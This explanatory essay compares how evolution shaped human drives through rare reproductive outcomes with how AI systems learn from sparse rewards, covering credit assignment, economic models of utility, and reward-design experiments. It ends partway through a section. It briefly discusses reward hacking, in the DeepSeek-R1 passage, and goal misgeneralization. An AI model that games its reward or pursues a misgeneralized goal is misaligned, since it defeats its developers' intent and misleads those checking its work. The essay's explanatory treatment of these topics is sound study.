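# How learned values relate to the sparse outcomes that shaped them, in humans and AI systems

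## What does it mean for a learned value to track a sparse outcome?

People eat because food tastes good and hunger is unpleasant. They have a sense of taste because ancestors who liked ripe fruit and fatty meat left more surviving relatives than those who did not, though nobody needs to think about this when eating. Natural selection acted through the survival of relatives, an outcome that came rarely and late, while each person learns what to like from a signal that comes with every mouthful. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when they want a result that is rare, slow or expensive to check and train a system on a more convenient measure instead. In both cases, one can ask whether the things an agent has learned to care about still bring about the outcome that shaped them.

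### Criterion, reward, value

An *outcome criterion* is the result by which some process selects or judges agents, such as reproductive success for an animal. A *reward signal* is the feedback the agent learns from. A *learned value* is something the agent has learned to pursue for its own sake. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes how the three connect in animals. Evolution gave animals certain rewards that don't depend on learning, called *primary rewards*, because they contributed to reproductive success. An animal then learns what predicts a primary reward, and the predictors become rewarding too, as the smell of a bakery does for someone who has eaten the bread. On this account, evolved rewards turn the remote pressure of fitness into an immediate pressure on the animal's behavior.

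The *first link* of the chain is the match between the criterion and the reward signal. It weakens when a soft drink tastes as good as fruit but is less healthy. AI researchers often call a failure of this link outer misalignment. The *second link* is the match between the reward signal and the values learned from it, and a failure here is often called inner misalignment. For example, a man who has lost his sense of smell but still cooks his grandmother's soup every Sunday has a value that no longer tracks the reward it grew from.

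For an AI system, the chain might start with a developer who wants software that works. During training, a computer runs each program the model writes against a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if the program passes them all. The model may come to pursue working software, passing tests, or some habit that happened to go along with passing tests. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope (2022) compares the human and AI chains and points out that evolution acted on human values only indirectly, through the genes that build the brain's learning process and reward circuitry. A person's values then developed from that learning process, that circuitry, and the person's surroundings. Pope makes this point as part of a dispute over whether evolution is a fair warning about AI, but the chain holds whichever side is right.

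Most of the vocabulary here comes from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. One complete attempt at a task is an episode. The *reward function* is the rule that fixes the number for each situation and action. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing: Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that assigns each possible action a probability in each situation. The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

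Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues set it to 0.99 in their simulations, so a reward of 1 received 1,000 steps ahead adds only about 0.00004 to the current return.

A *value function* is an agent's forecast of the return, or total future reward, from a given situation. It lets an agent that is rarely rewarded judge its position between rewards, as a chess player can sense that a game is going badly long before checkmate. The name could mislead here, because an agent could forecast reward well without valuing any particular thing for its own sake.

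### Four things that "sparse" can mean

*Inclusive fitness*, a measure devised by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and those of relatives weighted by relatedness. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* summarizes the calculation. It starts with the number of adult offspring the individual would have had without social interactions, then adds every gain or loss in offspring that the individual causes, to itself or to others, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness is 1 to oneself and 0 to a random member of the population; Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote Hamilton's figures of one-half for siblings and one-eighth for cousins. Offspring gained through another individual's help count toward the helper's inclusive fitness,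 not the recipient's, so that none are counted twice.

Selection favours an act when −c + br is above zero, where c is the number of offspring the actor gives up, b the number a relative gains, and r their relatedness. If a woman forgoes one child so that her sister (r = ½) can raise three more, the sum is −1 + ½ × 3 = ½, so selection favours the act. If the sister raises only one more, the sum is −½ and selection works against it.

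Writers who call an outcome sparse may mean that it is *rare*, happening only a few times over a long period, or that it is *delayed*. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the literature often confuses the two. In an old shower, every turn of the tap changes the temperature, but only ten seconds later, so the outcome is delayed but not rare. An outcome can also fall *beyond the agent's lifetime*, when the agent is no longer there to learn from it.

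The remaining sense is *low in information*: even when the result arrives, it reveals little about which actions mattered. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the real source of difficulty, and they have a neat demonstration. Take any task with a rare reward and add the same constant to the reward at every step. The agent now gets feedback all the time, the best policy is the same as before, and learning it is no easier. What matters on their analysis is the quantity

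I(A; Z | S) = E[ D( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) ) ]

In this formula, p(Z | s) is the distribution of possible returns from situation s, p(Z | s, a) is the distribution after the agent takes action a, and D measures how much the two differ. E averages this difference over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes. A task is information-sparse when this average is tiny for every policy the agent might start with, so at first its actions make almost no difference to its returns.

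| Sense of "sparse" | Inclusive fitness, for one person | Pass/fail reward at the end of an AI episode |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A few births in the family over decades | Once per episode, but over a great many episodes |
| Delayed | By years or decades | Until the last action |
| Beyond the agent's lifetime | In part: kin go on reproducing after the person's death | No: training goes on adjusting the model afterwards |
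| Low in information | One total for a whole life | One bit per episode at most |

Another reason inclusive fitness is low in information is that Hamilton defined it by what the individual *causes*. To know her own figure, the woman above would need to know how many children her sister would have raised without her, which she cannot observe. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, contrast evolution with learning. Evolution has a single value for each individual, the number of offspring, whereas the individual receives feedback through its senses all its life. They add that this rich feedback reflects only very indirectly how well the individual is doing. Nora Belrose, in a comment on Pope's essay, calls human values "pre-densified" because people get repeated feedback within their lifetimes about food, sex and love, but no such feedback about fitness.

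What it means to track a sparse outcome depends on what counts as the learner. Hamilton treated inclusive fitness as a property of an individual, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes rival views that treat it as a property of a trait or a lineage. A lineage is exposed to the outcome repeatedly over thousands of generations, while a person is exposed to it only once, and incompletely.

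### Finding the action that mattered

Someone who wins a long game has made many moves, and the win alone does not show which of them contributed to it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described this problem in 1961, and researchers call it *credit assignment*.

An agent that performs 1,000 actions and then learns only whether it succeeded or failed gets, on average, at most one bit of information from that result. It gets less if failure is the usual outcome (about 0.08 bits when one attempt in a hundred succeeds). If action 400 was a blunder, the failure doesn't show that, so the simplest learning rules mark down all 1,000 actions equally, including the 999 sound ones. The agent can single out the blunder only over many episodes, as those that contain it fail more often.

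If the same agent instead receives a score after every ten actions, a drop in the score after action 400 narrows the possible causes to ten actions. If each action adds to the final total independently of the others, an agent that sees only that total must detect one action's effect against the random variation of 999 others, while an agent scored every ten actions must detect it against the variation of nine. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to that variance, so the agent with only the final total needs roughly a hundred times as many to learn the same thing.

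That estimate fails when an action is rewarded much later. In a standard test task that Pignatelli and colleagues describe, the agent must pick up a key early to open a door near the end, with the reward behind it. If the agent is scored every ten actions and only on nearby gains, it gets no credit for picking up the key. Most methods also rely on recency, so they tend to reinforce the last few steps before a reward even when a much earlier step determined it.

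Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, now face far longer episodes than this. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a range of 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens for one answer to a hard competition math problem. When a model browses the web or repairs software, the count routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000, typically with one verdict at the end. Common methods spread that verdict evenly, so if one wrong step at the third turn makes the attempt fail, the dozens of correct steps after it get the same penalty. Earlier in training, the model learned to predict the next token of existing text, where every token yields a signal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats the success of reinforcement learning as puzzling for this reason.

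Sheer repetition must be part of the explanation. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic with rewards that simple rules could compute: one for a correct result and one for the right format. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and it went through 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million graded answers. The training method compared each answer with the others to the same question:

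A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a credit of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's credit. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them because it has no better answer to compare them with. The model's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting accuracy matters because a model has to succeed sometimes to learn from five million verdicts, and a complete beginner could fail every time.

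Repetition does not always show whether a choice helped, either. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden circumstance always coincides with the agent's choice and the outcome is always a success. The records fit a world in which the choice helped and one in which it did harm equally well, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Distinguishing them would require returning to the same situation and trying the other action, which AI developers can sometimes do by restoring a saved state of the environment.

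### Frequent feedback about the wrong thing

How dense a signal is doesn't determine whether it measures what anyone wanted. In a game where the object is to score points, a running score is both dense and exact. Arumugam and colleagues give distance to the goal as an example of a reward that provides information at every step. That distance is an excellent guide across an open field, but in a maze, distance measured straight through the walls can lead the agent into the dead end nearest the exit and keep it there.

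A sparse signal can mislead just as easily. DeepSeek's training judged programs against predefined test cases, but a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs. A correct final answer in mathematics may result from two errors that cancel out. Such a signal comes only once per attempt, but it is still a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the criterion and correlates with it imperfectly.

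Developers can use denser rewards. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists rewards for the accuracy of each step and rewards from a second model trained to imitate human or AI preferences, and it notes that a bare right-or-wrong reward makes learning noisy. But each added judgement can be mistaken. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers chose sparser feedback that they could trust more for reasoning tasks. They declined to use learned reward models, including those that score intermediate steps, because they had found such models vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the system in training earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

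### Tracking in behaviour and tracking in motive

An agent *tracks an outcome in behaviour* when its conduct brings the outcome about, whatever its motive. It *tracks the outcome in motive* when it wants the outcome itself and would change its conduct to keep securing it. Evolutionary biology mostly makes claims about behaviour. Wild and West say that, as a useful approximation, selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximise fitness. This description applies even to termites and oak trees, which presumably don't want to maximise fitness.

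Promoting an outcome and being motivated by it can each occur without the other. An ancestor who ate fruit for its sweetness promoted her fitness without thinking about it. A father who wants living descendants more than anything may treat his child's fever with a remedy that turns out to be poison, and so undermine the outcome he wants.

The difference shows under *distribution shift*, a change between the conditions in which an agent's values formed and those in which it acts on them. If a value tracks the outcome only in behaviour, it stops doing so when the old correlation breaks. The taste for sugar served people well when sweet foods were mostly fruit and honey, but it serves them less well in a supermarket. An agent that wants the outcome itself can notice the change and act differently, provided it understands the new conditions well enough. It also has to keep wanting the outcome,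 and new conditions can teach it new values.

Good conduct in training is therefore only limited evidence of what an AI system has learned to value. A model that pursues working software and a model that pursues passed tests will write much the same programs as long as the tests are thorough. Their programs will differ when the tests are weak or absent. If a model then continues to competently pursue the wrong goal, this is called *goal misgeneralization*.

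Pope applies the same test to the second link in people. He argues that humans are misaligned with their own reward circuitry because, in new conditions, they predictably pass up reward in favour of values they acquired earlier. Passing up reward does not necessarily make them do worse by the outcome criterion. A mother who refuses an intensely pleasurable drug because she loves her children forgoes reward, but her children are more likely to survive to adulthood.

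## Why did evolution give us many drives instead of one desire for descendants?

People enjoy food, warmth and sex for their own sake, and they still enjoy them when they are past having children. Someone who wanted descendants above everything else would treat these things as means to that end. Such a desire could adjust to new conditions in a way that a taste for sugar can't, so it is odd that people evolved many separate drives instead. Several economists have tried to explain this by pointing to how little one person can find out in a lifetime.

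In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) follows the game theorist Kenneth Binmore in comparing evolution to a *principal-agent problem*. In such a problem, an owner (the principal) wants good decisions from a manager (the agent) who knows things the owner doesn't. In the evolutionary version, nature is the owner and the individual is the manager. Instead of a contract, nature gives the individual a *utility function*, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how much the individual wants it. "Nature" here is shorthand for a long process in which people whose tastes led to more surviving children passed those tastes on, until nearly everyone had them.

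### Too few children to learn from

Robson argues that people couldn't notice which of their choices led to more children and repeat those, because nobody has enough children to learn from. In a stable population, a couple has about two children who survive, which is too few to tell whether their diet helped or they were lucky.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example. Option A leads to two children with probability 2/3 and one child with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. A person who doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once, keeps whichever produced more children, and tosses a coin if they tie. A produces more children with probability 4/9 (2/3 × 2/3), and the two tie with probability 4/9. The person therefore settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and on B, the worse option, with probability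 1/3, whereas someone born with a preference for A always chooses A.

Once both have settled, the person with the inborn taste averages 5/3 children and the experimenter 14/9, about 7% fewer. After ten generations, the first lineage would be about twice as large as the second. The experimenter could do better with more trials, but choosing correctly 95% of the time would take about eleven trials of each option, during which the experimenter would have about 33 children.

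People eat every day but have children only rarely. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) explores why this matters using a *two-armed bandit*, a repeated choice between two gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble yields some amount of consumption, which affects how fast the person has offspring. If the person's satisfaction, or utility, follows that rate, a simple rule of thumb soon finds the better gamble without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, Robson proves that any rule that succeeds whatever the odds must act as if it contained this same utility function.

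He compares a utility function to the scoring system of Deep Blue, a chess computer. Deep Blue could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored positions by the remaining pieces and their arrangement. A programmer could derive such scores from records of many complete games. A taste for fat resembles the points for a rook, because having a rook doesn't itself win the game, but players who kept their rooks have tended to win.

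The same reasoning explains why people inherit tastes rather than whole routines. In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, a person decides how to divide time among several foods and where to look for each. The value of a mixed diet stays the same for thousands of generations, so selection can build in a taste for one. The best place to find berries changes too quickly for selection to track, but the person can see where the berries are. If the whole problem had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have built in the search routine too, leaving the person little to decide.

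### Errors in the doubtful cases

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models a different weakness, in which an individual may have plenty of information but misjudges what it means. The individual meets an option, such as food that a rival is guarding. Taking it leads to success, meaning survival long enough to reproduce, with probability p, and leaving it leads to success with probability q. The individual gets a rough signal of each probability and converts both signals into estimates by one fixed rule. Success gives utility x and failure gives 0. Taking the option adds utility y, whatever happens afterwards. If y is 0, people eat only because they understand that eating helps them survive. If y is above 0, they also like eating.

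Only the ratio of y to x affects the choice, so Samuelson and Swinkels set x = 1. Let δ be the individual's estimate of p minus the estimate of q. The individual takes the option when y + δ is above zero, whereas the choice that favours reproduction is to take it when p − q is above zero. The best y satisfies

E[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

When δ = −y, the individual is exactly undecided, and the equation requires that taking the option be as good, on average, as not taking it. If taking it were better on average, a slightly larger y would lead to more successes by making the individual take the option in these cases, and if it were worse, a slightly smaller y would lead to more successes.

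For y = 0 to be best, the options must be equally good on average whenever the individual judges them equal. Someone who processes signals flawlessly always meets this condition. They still make mistakes because the signals are noisy, but no added taste would make those mistakes less common. Someone who processes signals badly could meet the condition by luck, if they are wrong in general but right when the options seem equal. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a tiny change in the environment can undo this luck, so y = 0 is "generically" best only for a flawless processor.

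The equation concerns doubtful cases, which can differ greatly from the average case. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. People who think a meal will raise their chance of survival by 60 percentage points overestimate the benefit, which averages 40. They would also eat if they knew the true figure, so the error does no harm. People who think the meal will lower their chance by 10 points go hungry, although eating would raise it by 5 on average. A taste for food of y = 0.2 would lead them to eat. Selection can therefore favour a stronger liking for food even among people who usually overestimate the benefit of eating.

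The best y is larger when a person's judgement is less informative. If the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y is 1, and the person eats regardless of what he or she believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People have some conscious control over it, but the urge overrides that control within seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they should stop blinking.

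A taste only partly makes up for poor information, though. In another of the paper's examples, q is always 1/3, and the individual sees p exactly but has a worthless signal of q. If p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the individual takes each signal at face value, the best y is 1/3. This taste raises the success rate from 50% to about 52.5%, whereas someone who knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time.

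Samuelson and Swinkels argue that people evolved tastes rather than better knowledge because tastes are much easier to adjust. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking leaves the most descendants, however complicated the chemistry behind it. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A, and of all the ways it affects health and births, would require a far larger set of coordinated changes. People also couldn't work such things out for themselves quickly enough. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, which a person who likes sex doesn't need to know.

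They also apply the argument to fear. An inborn fear is most useful where the only feedback is rare and fatal. For example, a swamp might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite per crossing and no other harm, while a mushroom might kill 2 in 1,000 eaters and make the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per exposure, yet many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. A person who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will almost certainly fall ill, survive and stop eating it. Someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp gets no warning, and has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings.

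Samuelson and Swinkels also use the model to explain temptation. Hunters may judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well, because they can observe them, but judge badly whether it is safe to skip a meal, because famines are rare. A high utility for steak would get them to eat when they should, but it would also send them on reckless hunts. If they instead feel worse when they leave a steak in front of them uneaten, they will eat what is at hand and still decide sensibly about hunting. On this account, the conflict a dieter feels in a steakhouse would also have arisen, and been useful, in the conditions that shaped our drives, so it need not mean that those drives are out of date.

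### Combining inherited and personal information

In their working paper *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) show that even a perfect reasoner would need drives. They divide information into s, which concerns lasting features of the world, such as the energy in fatty food, and t, which concerns local conditions, such as the position and strength of a hunter's prey. Selection can adapt people to s over many generations, but only the person on the spot observes t.

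If people were born knowing s, a desire for offspring alone would be enough. But nobody is born knowing, for example, that a mate's immune system affects the health of their children. Mates with compatible immune systems do seem to smell good to people, which can guide their choice without that knowledge. Evolution could also have hard-wired the right response to every local condition. People have some responses like this, such as enjoying a cold drink when they are hot, but the full list would be immense. Rayo and Robson therefore study a third arrangement, in which s shapes what people want and people then reason from t.

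In their notation x is the action and y is fitness, measured in offspring. The simplest case is

y = −(x − σ)²

where σ is the action that would turn out best, say the right amount of fat to eat. Eating too much or too little costs offspring in proportion to the square of the error. Both s and t equal σ plus random error, with variances v_s and v_t. Anyone who could use both signals would weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

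x* = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/v_s) / (1/v_s + 1/v_t)

A person who knows only t and wants only offspring will choose x = t. Now add a drive: a discomfort of k(x − s)² for departing from s. The person's expected utility, given t, becomes

−(x − t)² − v_t − k(x − s)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − t) + k(x − s) = 0, so the person chooses x = (t + ks) / (1 + k). This equals x* when k / (1 + k) = λ, which means k = λ / (1 − λ). The best utility function is therefore

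U = y − [λ / (1 − λ)](x − s)²

People with this utility function act as if they knew s, although they know only t and their own likes and dislikes. Rayo and Robson prove a similar result for a much wider class of fitness functions. A utility function that counts only offspring almost never leads to the best choice, but adding a suitable term for the action makes it do so.

If the inherited signal has a variance of 1 and the personal signal has a variance of 4, then λ = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the drive has a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The expected loss in fitness is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. A person who pursues offspring directly, using only the personal signal, loses 4 on average, or five times as much.

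If the world changes so that the best action moves by d but the inherited signal does not, a person who still gives that signal a weight of 0.8 makes an additional error of 0.8d, and their expected loss becomes 0.8 + 0.64d². The personal signal follows the new conditions, so a person who relies on it alone still has an expected loss of 4.

| Shift d | Drive and own judgement | Inherited signal only | Own judgement only |
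|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.56 | 10 | 4 |

The drive does worse than direct pursuit of fitness once 0.64d² exceeds 3.2, or when d is above about 2.24. In general, the break-even shift is the square root of v_s + v_t, so the worse a person's own information is, the larger the change has to be before the drive does worse. That square root is also the standard deviation of the difference between s and t in an unchanged world, so even there they differ by more than 2.24 about a third of the time. A person whose craving and judgement disagree by that much on one occasion therefore can't tell whether the craving is out of date.

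Better knowledge can also make a drive harmful, even without a shift. If nutritional science cut the variance of the personal signal from 4 to 0.25, people with the old drive would lose 0.65 on average, compared with 0.25 for people who followed their own judgement.

The formula also gives how strong each drive should be. The weight λ / (1 − λ) depends on how precise the inherited information is relative to the person's own, not on how much is at stake. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers meet so many. Hikers seldom have a good reason to approach a bear but often have a good reason to cross a river, so a strong inborn fear makes sense for bears and would get in the way at rivers. In a 2014 revision, Rayo and Robson explicitly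 reject the common view that people want things in proportion to how much those things contribute to fitness.

The explanations disagree about whether the best utility matches the contribution to offspring. In Robson's bandit problem it does. For Samuelson and Swinkels, it matches the error people make when they are undecided, and for Rayo and Robson, it depends on who has the better information. The explanations otherwise fit together reasonably well, since a real person has few children, reasons imperfectly and lacks the experience of thousands of ancestors. But they still lack measurements. The polar bear example is an anecdote, and testing the formula would require estimating λ for several dangers and comparing the estimates with how much people fear each one.

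### Could people have evolved to want grandchildren?

In the models of Samuelson and Swinkels and of Rayo and Robson, individuals can think about reproductive success and want it. Pope argues that ancestral people could not have wanted inclusive fitness, because they had no concept of it. Selection can act only on differences between individuals, and if nobody had the idea, nobody could value it more than a neighbour did. Pope quotes the AI researcher Alex Turner's account of the brain, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so people who never think about fitness never come to value it, even if their descendants later learn the concept. Pope also quotes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how trained systems acquire goals, which points out that ancestral people could not infer the existence of DNA from anything they saw or heard, so they would have needed an inborn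 model of it.

The argument is convincing for inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it, with relatives weighted by relatedness, but much weaker for a cruder goal, such as having many surviving grandchildren. Ancestral people could see their grandchildren, count them and grieve for them, so they presumably had the concept. They could also have differed in how much they cared, and if some of that difference was heritable, selection could have acted on it.

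A desire for grandchildren would have been a fairly good stand-in for fitness. Unlike a desire for babies, it can be satisfied only if children grow up and find mates. It would still fail in some cases. For example, a woman who forgoes one child so that her sister can raise three more increases her inclusive fitness but can expect fewer grandchildren. Extending the desire to nieces, nephews and their children would remove much of that error.

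Grandchildren, however, are even worse than children as something to learn from. If generations are 25 years apart, a woman's first grandchild arrives when she is about 50, too late for her to apply the lesson to her own childbearing. As a motive for planning, a desire for grandchildren would help only where people knew how to fulfill it. It could lead a grandmother to keep a toddler away from the fire or to feed a pregnant daughter first, but she still wouldn't know which foods prevent a deficiency she had never heard of. On the economists' reasoning, then, selection could have added a desire for grandchildren, but people would still have needed hunger and lust.

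A desire for descendants may also have added little. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an extra source of utility changes what a person does only when they are nearly undecided. When sex regularly led to births, and love of infants led parents to care for them, a further wish for descendants would have changed few decisions, so selection for it would have been weak. Reliable contraception created many more decisions that such a wish could affect, and modern birth rates suggest that for many people it isn't strong.

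People do have some desire for descendants. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on Pope's essay, mentions how much people care about lineage, legacy and having descendants, and he doubts that evolution was bound to fail to instill such a desire. He wonders whether social norms teach people this concern through rewards during their lives, but isn't sure that this would be enough. Rayo and Robson's economic model also includes the desire, since its utility function U still contains offspring, y, so people want both offspring and food. Pope's argument explains why nobody is born wanting inclusive fitness, but not why the wish for grandchildren is so often weaker than hunger. The arguments about scarce feedback and poor information explain this better.

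### Vromen's objections to Robson

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), the philosopher Jack Vromen criticises Robson's version of the theory in detail. He first objects that Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors ever faced anything like a two-armed bandit. That is true, but the bandit is meant to represent any repeated choice between options with unknown yields, and foragers must have faced many of those. Vromen also notes a tension in Robson's appeal to novelty. Selection can attach a utility to a new food only if that food stays important for many generations, and by then it is no longer new. Robson and Robalino's foraging model partly answers this objection, because the tastes in it are for things that have lasted and only the locations are new.

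Another objection is that Robson's rule of thumb may demand too much mental ability. A person has to try both options, keep a running total of the difference in satisfaction, and settle on one option when the total passes a threshold. Vromen doubts that ancestors whose emotions were still evolving could have done this. With a simpler rule, such as switching whenever the last result was disappointing, a person might switch back and forth forever. Some evidence supports Robson, who cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits, small woodland birds, faced a real two-armed bandit. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which option was better, and they came within 5% of the best possible payoff. If a great tit can manage this, an early human probably could, although the experiment doesn't show which rule the birds used.

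Vromen's charge that Robson assumes what he set out to explain is harder to answer. Robson shows that individuals with the right utility function, and the intelligence to use it, outdo others, but he doesn't show how creatures without any utility function came to have one. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the advantage of intelligence but not the origin of utility. Samuelson and Swinkels fill part of this gap by explaining that once people like steak at all, selection can adjust how strongly they like it through small changes, each an improvement on the last, but this leaves the first likings unexplained.

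Vromen also calls Robson's alternative, a creature whose genes dictate every choice, a straw man. One of Robson's arguments does depend on it. With N possible bundles of goods, an animal with a separate inborn choice for each pair would need N(N − 1)/2 choices, or 4,950 for 100 bundles, whereas an animal with one utility per bundle would need only 100 utilities. Vromen replies that nobody has shown why inborn behaviour should consist of choices between pairs, and that Robson confuses the difficulty of evolving a brain with the resources needed to run it. Both replies seem right, but the argument about having too few children doesn't depend on this comparison, because the alternative there is a person who learns from births.

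Vromen's most constructive point is that Robson overlooked a third possibility, which is that people have many specialised mechanisms, each responding to a particular kind of situation. Evolutionary psychologists and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's group hold this view. One proposed mechanism detects cheats, which would explain why people often fail a logic puzzle in its abstract form but do much better when the task is to catch someone breaking a social agreement. These mechanisms mix beliefs and desires, whereas Robson separates fixed desires from flexible beliefs. An example in Rayo and Robson's own paper supports Vromen. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but they readily learn it by watching a frightened monkey. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way, which suggests that their inheritance affects what they learn as well as what they want.

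None of this supports the idea of a single desire for descendants. If Vromen is right, people have more separate drives than the economists supposed, and less general reasoning to coordinate them. Vromen accepts that Robson's conclusions may be correct, but he is sure the arguments for them are inadequate.

### What the models assume

The models treat the result of evolution as the best available solution. Rayo and Robson say they do not model the trial and error that would produce it. Samuelson and Swinkels make the weaker claim that evolution finds solutions that are hard to improve on by small steps. Neither paper shows that the environment stayed stable for long enough, yet the case for drives depends on this, as the break-even point shows. Rayo and Robson accept that the mechanism may no longer serve reproduction in modern conditions, partly because of contraception. Singh and colleagues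 took a different approach in 2009 and used a computer to search for good reward functions.

The models also simplify what selection favours by counting only an individual's own surviving offspring. This leaves out help to siblings and cousins, which inclusive fitness was defined to account for. In the basic models of Samuelson and Swinkels and of Rayo and Robson, each person makes only one decision. Robson's bandit model allows many, but none of these models requires anyone to outwit anyone else. Schulz (2014) argues more generally that moving from fitness to utility is not straightforward and works only in special cases.

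Finally, the individuals in these models want exactly what their utility functions specify. The models explain why the first link described earlier, from reproductive success to reward, should run through many drives, but they take the second link for granted. Real people inherit a liking for sweetness and warmth, and then have to learn to love particular foods, homes and people.

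## Can an agent serve a sparse goal better when it is rewarded for something else?

A designer who wants a simulated animal to eat as much as possible could reward it only for eating. Singh and colleagues found that the animal ate more when it was also penalized slightly for being thirsty, even though drinking added nothing to its score. They tried thousands of reward functions on a learning agent and compared how well it did with each, whereas the economic models of drives support a similar conclusion by calculation.

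### The best reward for a particular learner

Their method starts from a fitness function F, which gives one score to an agent's entire life. The agent never sees this score. It learns only from a reward function r, which the experimenters take from a set R of candidates. They place the agent in an environment drawn at random from some range, let it live and learn there until its life ends, and apply F to the resulting history h. The *optimal reward function* is the candidate with the highest average score:

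r* = argmax E[ F(h) ], over all r in R

The average covers both the environments the agent might be born into and the chance events of each life.

If R includes a reward for fitness itself, then by definition the best candidate in R does at least as well as that reward on average across the chosen range of environments. This guarantee doesn't extend to environments outside that range.

An experiment is needed to find out whether rewarding an agent for something other than fitness makes it fitter, and by how much. An agent that knew from birth which behaviour led to the highest fitness would do as well as possible when rewarded for fitness, so no other reward could improve on that. Any gain from another reward must therefore come from the learner's limits, such as a short life or poor exploration, and the most helpful reward might be different for a better learner.

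### A small penalty for thirst

In the "hungry-thirsty" experiment, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, which barriers divide into four connected rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the locations vary from life to life. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so the agent has to keep going back for water.

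The agent learns by *Q-learning*. It keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation, updates the estimate after every step, and usually takes the action that looks best. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
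| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Singh and colleagues disregard the lower row, which seems to reward thirst, when they measure the penalty for thirst, because agents are so rarely in those two states. In the upper row, being thirsty lowers the agent's reward by 0.04 per step. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps, so it prevents a loss of about 0.4, while a meal eaten when not thirsty raises the reward by 0.51. The agent therefore gains nearly as much from a drink as from a meal, without having to reach the food first.

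Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than ignoring thirst. If the penalty were 0.4 and the other rewards stayed the same, a drink would be worth about as much as eight meals. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

Singh and colleagues checked whether rewarding thirst relief won only because the alternative was badly designed. A reward that was positive for eating and zero otherwise did very poorly. They suggest this is because the agent starts with estimates near zero for every action. If each uneventful step gives a small negative reward, the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. They therefore also tested reward functions with any one value for eating and any other for everything else, which allows a negative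 reward for uneventful steps. Many reward functions with a thirst penalty still beat the best of these.

Picking the best of 3,240 noisy averages also favours lucky candidates. But Singh and colleagues report differences significant at p < 10⁻⁵, and multiplying that by 3,240 to correct for the number of candidates still gives only about 0.03. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst, which would be unlikely if they had won by luck.

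### Opening empty boxes

In another of their experiments, the food is inside two boxes. A closed box has food in it, and the agent has to open the box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and no food appears in the first 10,000, so its fitness can't increase during the first half of its life.

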